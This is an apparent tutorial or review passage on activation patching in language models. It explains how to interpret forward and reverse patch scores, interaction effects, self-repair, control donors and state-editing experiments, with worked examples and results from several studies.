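An average curve can hide groups of prompts that behave differently. In Rana's experiment, the prompt bans a word. Copying the final token's vector from the run without the ban changed the word's probability by less than 0.01 at each of the first 18 of the model's 28 layers (layers 0 to 17). In later layers, the effect had opposite signs depending on whether the model had obeyed the ban.

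| Change in the word's probability | Layers 0–17 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model obeyed | below 0.01 in size | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Where the model broke the ban | below 0.01 in size | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The effect also appears at different layers in the two groups. The score here is each change divided by its group's value after the last block. Where the model broke the ban, the score reaches at least 1 by layers 24 and 25. Where the model obeyed, the score is still below 0.2 at those layers and reaches about 0.6 at layer 26. The information that made the ban backfire was therefore in place several blocks before most of the information that led the model to obey.

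Each group contains 125 prompts, so pooling them would average the two rows. The average change would be about −0.05 at layers 24 and 25, and about +0.13 after the last block. The pooled score at layers 24 and 25 would then be roughly −0.4, which describes neither group. However, splitting the data by outcome introduces a selection effect. Rana counts a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the ban contains the word, so the failures are partly selected for giving the word a high probability in that run. This selection explains some of the difference in sign.

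### Why one layer is a weak summary

The score is always 1 after the last block, so an earlier peak has to be above 1. In the four-block example, the peak of 1.25 came at the layer where the copied vector was most one-sided, before the model had finished processing the evidence. That peak therefore did not mark the layer where the model made its decision, although papers often reduce a curve to its peak and describe it that way.

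A high score also doesn't show that the block just before the patch produced the effect, since the copied vector includes the output of every earlier block. In Rana's patches, replacing only the attention output of a single block changed the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.10, compared with 0.38 for the whole stream. The increase in score from one layer to the next is a better guide to what a block contributes. In the comparison task, Hindupur and colleagues chose layer 20 because the score rose most there. However, the increase doesn't measure any processing of information that had already reached the final token.

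The first layer above a threshold depends on the threshold. Variengien and Winsor say that they chose their 80% cutoff arbitrarily, and their count of successful transfers also depends on the cutoff. The combined answer passed 70% of the model's usual probability in 98 of 106 combinations, but Alexandre Variengien reports that it passed 90% in only 56. A curve that crosses the threshold and later falls below it has no clear first layer.

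Averaging over prompt pairs can make the chosen layer depend even more on the threshold. Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 at layer 10 in half of the pairs and at layer 20 in the other half. The average is then 0.5 from layer 10 to layer 19, so it crosses a threshold of 0.4 at layer 10 but doesn't cross a threshold of 0.6 until layer 20. Readers could also mistake the plateau for a gradual process, which doesn't occur in any of the pairs. Plotting some individual curves behind the average would show the two jumps.

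## What a score near 0 establishes, and what the reverse patch adds

If the curve stays at 0 up to layer 20, the result at each of those layers shows only that writing this clean vector once, at that layer, into this corrupted prompt does not move this margin. There are several possible explanations, and under some of them the model does use the vector. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, tells readers that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere", but that is only one of the possible explanations.

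After the patch, only the earlier positions still hold corrupted vectors. If the clean and corrupted margins differ, a score of 0 therefore means that what the later blocks read from those positions is enough to produce the corrupted preference, even though the final position starts from the clean vector.

### Information at other positions

Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, trained short sequences of vectors that, when placed before the prompt, make a model change its correct answers about syllogisms. Only the corrupted run had this prefix. Chen copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted run at one late layer and scored recovery with the usual formula.

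| Model | Layer | Final token only | Syllogism tokens only | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 of 60 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 of 40 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 of 36 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

In the 24 Gemma cases where a prefix turned "valid" into "invalid", patching the final token alone gave a score of 0.012, while patching all prompt tokens together gave 0.786. So most of the difference was recoverable at that layer, but not from the final token's vector alone. The broader patch also covers the instructions, the answer labels and the final token. Apart from the final token, Chen didn't patch these regions separately, so we can't tell which of them matter or whether several have to change together. The prefix stays in place in every patched run, which may be why the broader patch scores below 1.

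Another possibility is that the model uses information that is the same in both runs. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a 28-layer encoder that chooses between options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model computes the option's score. The corrupted prompts paired every name with another option's description. Laya then often chose the option with the right name instead of the one with the right description, which the paper calls the name shortcut.

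Copying clean states at the description tokens restored almost nothing at any layer (at most 0.05 in magnitude). The descriptions were worded identically in both runs, so there was little to restore. The model does use them, though. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention from the markers to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the name shortcut rose from 75.0% to 90.6% on held-out question types. Similarly, a final-token vector may hold an instruction that the model needs but that both prompts contain, such as "maximise points".

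### Later blocks can read the corrupted prompt again

The markers in Laya play the same role as the final token in a language model, because the model computes its answer there. Khan and colleagues also patched the markers, and the score depended strongly on the layer.

| Clean states copied | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers, first two question types | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
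| Markers, held-out question types | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names, first two question types | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Patching in a clean marker before layer 13 has almost no effect because the markers read the swapped names again in layers 13 to 16. A separate experiment supports this explanation. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced the shortcut from 66.9% to 16.2%, while accuracy on the original prompts stayed at about 90%.

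A probe could identify the name from the marker's state as early as layer 0, so the early vectors held some information about it. The patch doesn't show whether later layers could use that information. They may have been unable to, or they may have used it but given more weight to what they read from the prompt. To separate these cases in a language model, a researcher could repeat the final-token patch while blocking attention from the final position to the words that differ. The corrupted run would need the same block, since blocking attention can change the margin by itself. If the clean vector then moves the margin, it held usable information that had been overridden by what later layers read from the prompt.

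### Patching one block or every later block

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran the one-layer test. Each prompt showed ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. The clean prompt gave each example its correct answer. The corrupted prompt shuffled these answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Using 64 prompts per model, the researchers copied the final token's clean vector into the corrupted run after block 7 of Qwen2.5-7B (turning verbs into the past tense) and after block 8 of Llama-3.1-8B (translation).

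For comparison, the researchers copied in the matching clean vector after the chosen block and again after every later block. This reference patch made both models choose the right answer on all 64 prompts. It raised the margin by an average of 4.41 nats (units of natural log-probability) in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 82 and 14. They divided the effect of the one-block patch by this reference gain.

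| Model | One-block patch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.014 | 0.005 to 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.015 | −0.041 to 0.005 |

The architecture guarantees most of the reference patch's success, so the contrast is less dramatic than it looks. The final token can't affect earlier positions, so each overwrite at the final position erases the effect of the previous one. For the next token, patching after each of blocks 7 to 28 is therefore equivalent to patching once after block 28, which always reproduces the clean logits. Shih and colleagues score whole answers, and the later tokens of an answer can still attend to the shuffled examples, so their reference needn't match the clean run exactly, and they don't treat it as an upper bound.

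The reference shows that there was a real preference to restore and that the code wrote to the right place. It can't show that the final token's vector encoded the task at any block before the last, because replacing the vector at the last block would produce the same next-token logits even if the earlier vectors were useless. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the reference doesn't show that any single block is sufficient.

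The two scores near 0 are also less surprising given how late the task information arrives. To build their steering vectors, the researchers selected attention heads whose output at the final token promotes the right answer. These heads were in blocks 16 to 18 of Qwen and block 13 of Llama, well after the patched blocks, so they read the shuffled examples after the patch has been applied. A patch after block 18 might score much higher, but the experiment tested only one block per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

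The clean and corrupted vectors may also have been too similar at those blocks for a swap to matter. The median distance between them was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama, while the steering vectors that did change the answers had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22. When Shih and colleagues stretched the clean-minus-corrupted difference to the length of the steering vector, its effect rose to 0.61 of the reference in Qwen but was −0.10 in Llama. So in Qwen, the difference pointed in a direction that could influence the answer, but it was far too short to do so at its original length. This doesn't show that the direction is special, since a steering vector for a different task scored 0.67 at the same length.

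### Joint and opposing effects

A vector can also score 0 because the model needs it together with something that is still corrupted. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) limited which layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B could process a person's name in prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The other layers received the activations for someone else, such as Bill Gates. For most facts, retrieval worked with a set of several layers, often with gaps between them, and failed if any layer was removed from the set. Most facts also had at least one alternative set that worked, usually deeper and longer.

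A score near 0 can also result from effects that cancel. Suppose the clean vector differs from the corrupted one in two ways, and one adds 2 to the margin while the other subtracts 2. The score is 0 although the model uses both differences. Opposing effects are common at the final token. When researchers restored one head at a time in GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary, the strongest name mover raised the margin by 2.575, while two heads that favour the wrong name lowered it by about 0.8 and 1.6. In late layers, the full residual-stream vector contains the output of all three heads.

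### The reverse patch

So far, every patch has copied from the clean run into the corrupted one. The reverse patch, or noising, runs the clean prompt and overwrites its final-token vector with the corrupted one:

reverse score = (m_clean − m_reverse) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

A reverse score of 0 means the clean preference survives, and 1 means the corrupted preference replaces it. The forward patch tests whether the clean vector is sufficient, and the reverse patch tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates.

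We can apply their AND and OR gates to the final token by treating its vector at layer ℓ as one input and the context (all earlier positions at that layer) as the other. Suppose the clean margin is +3 and the corrupted margin is −1. With an AND gate, the margin is +3 only if both inputs are clean, while with an OR gate, one clean input is enough.

| How the margin depends on the inputs | Margin after forward patch | Forward score | Margin after reverse patch | Reverse score |
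|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| OR: needs either | +3 | 1 | +3 | 0 |
| Context only | −1 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Vector only | +3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Half from each | +1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 |

The first and third rows have the same forward score, so only the reverse patch distinguishes the case where the model depends on the vector from the case where the difference between the two vectors doesn't affect its output.

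Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical AND gate. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using a head in its first block to copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next block responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt is two random words. If we copy only the embedding of "Peace" into the final position of the corrupted run, the head still copies a random word and the neuron doesn't respond, so the forward score is 0. Replacing the embedding of "Peace" with a random word's in the clean run destroys the answer, so the reverse score is 1. If we patch after the first block instead, the final vector holds both words, and the forward score rises to 1.

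Variengien and Winsor's results imply a similar pattern in the middle layers of Pythia-2.8b. Their forward patch put the request for a city into Bob's story, and the model output "Paris" instead of "London". A reverse patch would put the request for a character into Alice's story, which should change the output from "London" to "Alice".

#### Two useful equivalences

A reverse patch is a forward patch with the labels "clean" and "corrupted" exchanged. In the game with points and pain, the forward patch tests whether the vector from the pain prompt can make the model choose "2" when option 3 brings pleasure. The reverse patch tests whether the vector from the pleasure prompt can make it choose "3" when that option brings pain. A reverse score of 1 shows that the clean vector is "necessary" only in a limited sense, since the model might switch because the clean vector is missing or because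 the corrupted vector actively promotes the other answer.

It also means some published averages already mix the two directions. The TransformerLens demo runs each pair in both directions, so its average forward score is the average of the forward and reverse scores for each pair. That average would be 0.5 for an AND gate, an OR gate and an even split.

The second equivalence links the reverse patch to patches at other positions. After a reverse patch at layer ℓ, the final position holds the corrupted vector and every earlier position holds a clean one. If the prompts have equal length, copying the clean vectors at all positions except the last into the corrupted run creates exactly the same state. The later blocks therefore produce the same output, and

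reverse score for the final token = 1 − forward score for all the other tokens

Yan's results on addition in Llama-3-8B can be read this way. Up to layer 16, patching every token except the last transferred the donor's sum about 99% of the time, so replacing only the last token would have changed about 1% of the answers. In those layers, the final token's vector was neither sufficient nor necessary. This is much stronger evidence than a forward score of 0 alone that the model wasn't yet relying on that vector.

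In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts shapes and reads its answer from a special token. By the middle layers, a probe could identify the count from that token with more than 90% accuracy. But patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers, both when they copied it from a two-object image to a one-object image and when they did the reverse. They suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that attention was still writing new information into the token. Neither an OR gate nor an AND gate could produce low scores in both directions, because an OR gate would have a high forward score and an AND gate would have a high reverse score.

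### The two directions as indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis makes the difference between the directions precise. Let Y(s, t) be the margin when the context at layer ℓ comes from run s and the final-token vector from run t. Write c for clean and k for corrupted, so that Y(c, c) = +3 and Y(k, k) = −1. The vector is the mediator, and the raw effects of the two patches are

forward effect = Y(k, c) − Y(k, k)

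reverse effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k)

Both are indirect effects, because they change the mediator and keep the rest of the input fixed. They differ in what that rest is. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

reverse effect − forward effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k) − Y(k, c) + Y(k, k)

This is 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 4 for the AND gate, 3 − 3 − 3 − 1 = −4 for the OR gate, and 0 for the other three rows of the table. Dividing it by the gap gives the difference between the two scores.

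In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) follow the statistician Tyler VanderWeele in calling the forward effect the pure indirect effect and the reverse effect the natural indirect effect. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used that term for the forward effect. Two papers that report a "natural indirect effect" may therefore describe patches in opposite directions.

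The total gap also splits into three parts:

gap = forward effect + direct effect + interaction

where the direct effect is Y(c, k) − Y(k, k), the change from cleaning the context while the final vector stays corrupted. A forward score of 0 removes only the first part. The remaining gap could come entirely from the context, entirely from the interaction, or from a mixture. If the reverse score is also 0, the interaction is 0 too, and the context accounts for the whole gap.

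Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared forward and reverse patching for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of sentences like the one about John and Mary. The corrupted sentences contained three different names. The strongest name mover, head 9 in layer 9, had a forward effect of +2.575 but a reverse effect of only +0.294. This head can supply the answer by itself, but the model performs almost as well when the head fails.

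By contrast, nine other heads, which help the model notice and locate the repeated name, had forward effects close to 0. Only one of them ranked among the top 26 heads by forward effect, but all nine did by reverse effect. Restoring one of these heads in a sentence without a repeated name has little effect because the heads it works with still have nothing to detect, so a researcher who ran only the forward patch would dismiss heads that the model needs.

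The interaction depends on both the prompts and the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it is limited by how much the patched component changes, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how curved the remaining computation is. It is zero if the effects of those two changes add up. In GPT-2 small, the forward and reverse rankings of the heads had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed in whether one noun was singular or plural, and 0.919 when two names were swapped. With the three-name corruption, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

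In final-token experiments, the reverse patch can add information even when the prompts are closely matched. For a residual-stream vector at the final token, the bypass consists of the earlier positions. Later attention layers multiply a query computed from the final vector by keys computed from those positions, so we shouldn't expect the effects of the vector and the bypass to add up.

Components also interact. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, and removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than removing the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit favoured the correct name when the circuit was intact but the wrong name when it was removed, which no set of single-head scores would have revealed.

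### Backup components and self-repair

A reverse score of 0 can be misleading too. When an intervention disables part of a model, other parts often make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda treat backup components as an OR gate and cite a 2023 study of this "Hydra effect" in which other components restored about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose a final-token vector contributes 2 units of a 4-unit gap. Without repair, its reverse score would be 0.5. If later heads read the clean context and replace 70% of the loss, the score falls to 0.15.

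It is unclear how much of this repair comes from components that switch on when others fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it mostly reflects opposition that was already present. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the model's preference between "true" and "false". They then changed those neurons' activations in steps from their clean value, past the midpoint, to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer; this last step is a reverse patch.

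Most of the downstream components changed linearly as the signal weakened, whereas a backup that switches on should not respond until enough of the signal is gone. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from 0, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. They opposed it in the clean run too, so weakening the signal also weakened the opposition, which looks like repair. Lines fitted to three of the steps explained 65% to 91% of the variance at steps in between, depending on the model. The share of opposing components may not be typical, because the researchers selected components connected to words for truth and falsity.

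Other results suggest that both mechanisms exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup heads' response grew, while the heads that normally suppress copying lost almost all their effect. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. When the name movers were removed, another backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and one more went from harming the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

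Opposition proportional to the signal reduces the forward and reverse effects by the same amount, so it creates no interaction. A backup that works only when the main signal is missing mainly reduces the reverse effect, because it has no clean answer to supply in a corrupted context. It therefore produces a high forward score and a low reverse score, the pattern seen in the strongest name mover.

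To find such backups, researchers have to disable the main component and then test the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much each head's effect grows once a primary group of heads is disabled. In 11 of 12 held-out tests, this growth correlated positively with the repair the heads provided.

### When a 0 is informative

A forward score near 0 is worth interpreting only if the gap is wide and the confidence interval is narrow. A score that is not significantly different from 0 is not enough, since a noisy experiment can produce one when the true score is 0.4. A better test is to decide in advance which effect would be too small to matter, say 0.05, and check that the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Both intervals that Shih and colleagues report would pass. The Qwen interval excludes 0, so that patch probably had an effect, but a tiny one.

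A score near 0 is informative only if the patch after the last block scores 1 on the same prompts, because a hook that never runs also produces exactly 0 at every layer. Reporting the distance between the clean and corrupted vectors at each layer helps too. If the vectors are nearly identical, the patch changes little, and a score of 0 does not show how the model would respond to a larger difference.

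The next step is the reverse patch, which takes the same number of runs as the forward one. If it scores close to 1, the forward 0 isn't evidence against causal use, because the model's preference depends on which vector is present. If both scores are near 0, the difference between the two vectors has almost no effect on the margin in either context. Self-repair could still mask a contribution in the clean run, but a vector that could supply the answer by itself would have raised the forward score.

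Joint patches test whether the final vector has an effect in combination with vectors at other positions. In the game, a researcher could copy the clean vectors at the clause about option 3, at the final token, and at both. Suppose patching the clause scores 0.3, patching the final token scores 0, and patching both scores 0.9. The final vector then adds 0.6 once the clause is patched, an effect that doesn't appear when the final token is patched alone. If patching both also scores 0.3, the final vector adds nothing to the clause patch. The joint patch has to leave some of the differing positions corrupted, because patching all of them gives a score of 1 in any model.

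Even a vector that scores 0 in both the forward and reverse patches and adds nothing to a joint patch may contain parts whose effects cancel. To test for this, researchers have to patch individual directions within the vector, as Feucht and colleagues did to separate the starting day from the number of days.

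## What a score near 1 establishes

If a patch after block 20 of 42 scores 0.97, copying the clean run's final-token vector at that layer was enough to restore almost all of the clean margin, even though the remaining 22 blocks still took input from the corrupted prompt. This result applies only to the whole vector, this margin and this corrupted context. After the last block the score is always 1, so a high score there is uninformative.

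Researchers usually want to conclude more than this. The table lists four stronger claims, with the evidence each one needs.

| Stronger claim | Meaning in the "2 or 3" game | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The preference depends on this vector | without the vector, the model would not choose "2" | the reverse patch |
| A named concept in the vector did the work | the margin moved because of information about pain, not because the vector already held the digit | donors that share the concept but not the answer |
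| The model computes from the concept | later blocks weigh the pain against the points | a change in the recipient prompt that should change what follows from the concept |
| The result holds for other prompts | the same layer works with new wordings and new options | prompts that played no part in choosing the layer |

A vector can score 1 in the forward direction and 0 in the reverse one, so even dependence doesn't follow from a high score.

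### The answer and the reason for it

In the game, the clean prompt attaches pain to option 3 and the model answers "2". The final-token vector at some layer may hold only the answer, "say 2", which later blocks carry to the output. It may instead hold only the reason, "option 3 is painful". If later blocks rely on that reason over the promise of pleasure in the corrupted prompt, they compare the options again and also produce "2". In both cases the patched margin is +3 and the score is 1.

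The formula uses only the three margins, which are the same in both cases. More pairs of the same design won't help, because the reason and the answer change together in each pair. To separate the two, a researcher needs donors in which the same reason leads to a different label.

### A two-by-two donor test

Suppose the recipient prompt offers two lettered options, "A: 2 points" and "B: 3 points and pleasure". The model answers "B", with a margin of −1 for A over B. The clean prompt replaces pleasure with pain and gives a margin of +3. Four donor prompts cover every combination of feeling (pleasure or pain) and answer ("A" or "B").

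| | Donor answers "A" | Donor answers "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Pain on the three-point option | A: 2 points; B: 3 points and pain | A: 3 points and pain; B: 2 points |
| Pleasure on the three-point option | A: 3 points and pleasure; B: 2 points | A: 2 points; B: 3 points and pleasure |

The researcher patches each donor's final-token vector into the same recipient and scores each patch against the same two margins, −1 and +3. The donor with pleasure and the answer "B" needs different wording from the recipient, because otherwise the patch would replace the recipient's vector with an identical one.

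| What the vector contributes | Pain, "A" | Pain, "B" | Pleasure, "A" | Pleasure, "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the letter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| only the feeling attached to the three-point option | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| half from each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| only disruption, which brings the margin to 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An ordinary experiment runs only the donor with pain and the answer "A", for which the first three hypotheses all predict a score of 1. With all four scores, the average for the pain donors minus the average for the pleasure donors measures the effect of the feeling. Subtracting the average for the "B" donors from the average for the "A" donors measures the effect of the letter. Disruption that is equal for all donors cancels out in both differences.

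The test can't distinguish a vector that encodes "option A is painful" from one that encodes "say B", because both are tied to a letter and produce the same four scores. A recipient prompt that asks which option to avoid can help tell them apart. If the donor with pain on option B now makes the model answer "B", its vector can't have encoded only "say A". An answer of "A" would be harder to interpret, because the vector may also have transferred the donor's question, as in Variengien and Winsor's mixed answers.

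Wessel (2026) ran a very similar test in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. Wessel gave three small models patterns of three words, in which the last word repeated either the first or the second, and had them complete a new pattern. Some pairs of prompts had different rules but the same answer word, while others had the same rule but different answer words. At the last position, one group of attention heads responded to the rule and another to the answer word.

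Wessel then copied the outputs of the rule heads from donor prompts with ten examples into recipient prompts with one. Some donors followed the same rule with entirely different words, so copying their answer would have produced a wrong word. In Llama 3.1-8B, the patch raised accuracy on the first rule from 60% to 83% whether or not the donor shared the recipient's words, so the heads transferred the rule rather than the answer. On the same rule, donors with different words produced 69% of the full effect in Gemma 2-2B and 52% in Qwen 3-4B, so part of what the heads transferred in those models was tied to particular words. Patching the whole residual stream would have copied the outputs of both the rule heads and the answer heads.

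Shih and colleagues found the opposite pattern for their steering vectors. They kept the same task but changed which output label stood for which answer. The unedited models used the new mapping, but the effect of the steering vectors did not reverse with it. Part of the effect stayed tied to the literal label, so the vectors did not simply represent "the correct answer".

### Damage mistaken for recovery

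A forward patch removes the corrupted vector and supplies the clean one, and removal alone can raise the score. Suppose the margin of "2" over "3" is +3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. Patching in a vector that carries no information about the answer removes the preference for "3" and leaves the model indifferent between the two digits. The margin rises from −1 to 0, which scores 0.25, even though the patch restored none of the preference for "2".

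A patched run with no preference between the two answers gets the same score as the point where the choice flips, so its score also depends on where 0 falls between the clean and corrupted margins.

| Clean margin | Corrupted margin | Score if the patch leaves no preference |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | 0.25 |
| +1 | −3 | 0.75 |
| +0.2 | −3.8 | 0.95 |

With a weak clean preference, a score near 1 can therefore come from damage alone. Running each pair in both directions doesn't solve the problem, because damage alone still gives an average score of exactly 0.5 for any pair. With margins of +3 and −1, for example, the scores are 0.25 in one direction and 0.75 in the other.

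A changed answer doesn't rule out damage either. A disrupted model may have a default preference, such as favouring "2" by half a logit whatever the prompt. In the first row, that default would produce a score of 0.375 and switch the answer from "3" to "2". The researcher has to patch in a meaningless vector to find out what it does in a particular model.

### Donors that should not work

Several control donors are available, and they differ in how much of the clean vector they preserve.

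| Donor | What it has in common with the clean vector |
|---|---|
| Another clean prompt with the same reason, reworded | the reason, and perhaps the answer |
| Shuffled: clean vectors reassigned among the pairs | the task and the answer format, but not this pair's content |
| Unrelated: a prompt on another subject that ends in the same token | the final token and a natural activation |
| Random numbers with the same length or spread | only the size |
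| Zeros | nothing |

Random and zero vectors are easy to produce, but they are unlike anything the model computes and may do more damage than a natural vector would. Shuffled donors are the more demanding control, but the correct answer needs to vary across pairs. If every clean prompt leads to "2", a shuffled donor still contains that answer.

*Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (Tai, 2026) compared such donors on school mathematics problems. Tai surrounded each problem with misleading text, either worked examples with wrong answers or a riddle, and kept only problems that the model solved without this text and failed with it. The patch replaced the vector at the last position in one layer while the model produced the first token of its response, and the model then wrote the rest normally. The table shows how often the final number was correct.

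| Model and misleading text | Problems | Clean | Random | Zero | Clean, from another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong examples | 22 | 45.5% | 36.4–50.0% | 40.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, riddle | 100 | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B, riddle | 100 | 45% | 40–45% | 31% | 50% |
| Llama3-8B, wrong examples | 100 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |

In the first row, Tai could not tell clean, random and zero vectors apart. A vector of zeros carries no solution, yet it did nearly as well as the clean vector, so the clean result alone doesn't show that the clean vector carried the solution to almost half of the problems. Tai notes that this doesn't prove the three are equivalent. With 22 problems, the 95% interval for the advantage of clean over random runs from −18 to +27 percentage points.

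The larger samples are more informative. With the riddle, the clean vector did no better than a random one in either model, but both vectors did better than zeros, so the vector's size seems to matter more than its content. In Llama3-8B with wrong examples, the clean vector beat the random one by 18 points, with an interval from 8 to 28. This advantage is about a quarter of the 70% that a report would present first, and it comes from a single set of random vectors.

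Meaningless vectors can succeed here partly because of how Tai selected the problems. The unpatched model failed on all of them, so no patch could lower the success rate. The model also writes up to 300 tokens after the patch, which gives it many chances to attend to the problem again once the patch has disrupted the influence of the misleading text. A margin measured at the next token leaves less room for this recovery, so Tai's percentages don't predict how a random donor would score in the "2 or 3" game.

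Natural donors from the wrong problem also worked well. With the riddle in Qwen2.5-7B, the clean vector from the same problem recovered 60% of a first sample of 30 problems, and one from a different problem recovered 43%. A single vector reused for every problem recovered 55% of 31 problems, close to the 61% recovered with each problem's own clean vector. Much of the recovery therefore can't have depended on information about the particular problem.

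Tai also proves that results from clean patches alone cannot show whether random vectors would work as well. If two models have identical recovery from clean vectors at every layer, but random vectors work equally well in one and do nothing in the other, any rule that uses only the clean results must reach the same conclusion about both models and so be wrong about one. Comparing clean and random vectors can take many prompts. By Tai's bound, about 740 are enough to decide with 95% confidence whether the clean vector's advantage exceeds a chosen threshold, if the true advantage is 10 points from that threshold.

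A donor can also succeed by changing how the model answers. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, took vectors from a model's step-by-step solution and wrote them into the last position of a prompt that asked for the answer only. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least one such patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, but the search covered every token of the solution and half of the layers, and that many attempts raises the success rate. When random vectors of the same length replaced the patches that had worked, they still succeeded 20.7% of the time.

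Vectors from verbs succeeded more often than vectors from the numbers in a calculation (41.8% against 13.2%). Mehrafarin and colleagues report that patches from verbs and names more often made the model write out correct reasoning, while those from mathematical tokens tended to produce short answers that were usually wrong. Some successful vectors may therefore have carried little more than an instruction to reason step by step. Llama solves 84.6% of the problems when it reasons and 8.7% when it answers directly, so such an instruction could account for a large recovery. Patching in vectors from step-by-step solutions to other problems would measure how much recovery the instruction alone can produce.

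### Does the model compute from the copied state?

Even a donor that carries the right concept might affect the answer through a learned association, such as "pain, so say the lower number". To show that a model computes from a state, an experiment has to change what should follow from that state. Shih and colleagues did this in a task where the rule is known exactly.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. A state consists of a position on a two-by-two grid and a hidden bit, 0 or 1. The grid position depends only on which moves have occurred, but the hidden bit also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it. The researchers used two versions of the rules, based on the eight-element mathematical groups Q8 and D8.

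The edit took place at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit. Let μ(s) be the average vector at that token for state s, and let s′ be the same state with the hidden bit reversed. The edited vector is

z′ = z + P[μ(s′) − μ(s)]

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional residual stream. This is what "rank-16" means. The visible text didn't change, so the prompt still showed the original bit. If the model computes from the edited state, its next bit should be the one that the upcoming move produces from s′.

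This happened in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or outside the chosen subspace, produced that bit about 2% of the time. The control rate is near 0 rather than 50% because an ineffective edit leaves the model following the original state, whose correct next bit is always the opposite one. Replacing the whole vector with the average for s′ worked no better than the 16-dimensional edit.

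So far, the edit could still have inserted an answer, such as "write 0 next", instead of setting the hidden bit. Shih and colleagues therefore kept the edited state and changed the upcoming move. If the edit sets the hidden bit to 0, the model should write 0 after a move that preserves the bit and 1 after a move that reverses it. An inserted answer would be the same after either move. The model wrote the bit that fit the actual move more often than the bit that fit the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

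The edit could also have carried over a continuation from the prompts used to build it. To test this, the researchers took the vector from one real occurrence of the edited state, in a donor sequence where the next move had led to the opposite bit from the one the recipient's move required. If the edit carried over a continuation, the model would write the donor's next bit. In Q8, the model wrote the bit required by the recipient's own move in 80% of cases and the donor's next bit in 20%, a difference of 60 points. In D8, the difference was about 80 points.

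These results support the claim that the model uses the state, because the correct output depends on both the edited bit and the move, and the edit supplied only the bit. The model had to combine that bit with information in the recipient prompt. In Mistral-7B, the edit succeeded in 93% and 94% of cases, and both controls gave differences of 84 to 89 points. Shih and colleagues also traced part of the route the bit takes through the model. In Q8, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the written bit to the position where the model predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the effect. In D8, blocking any single component removed at most 24%.

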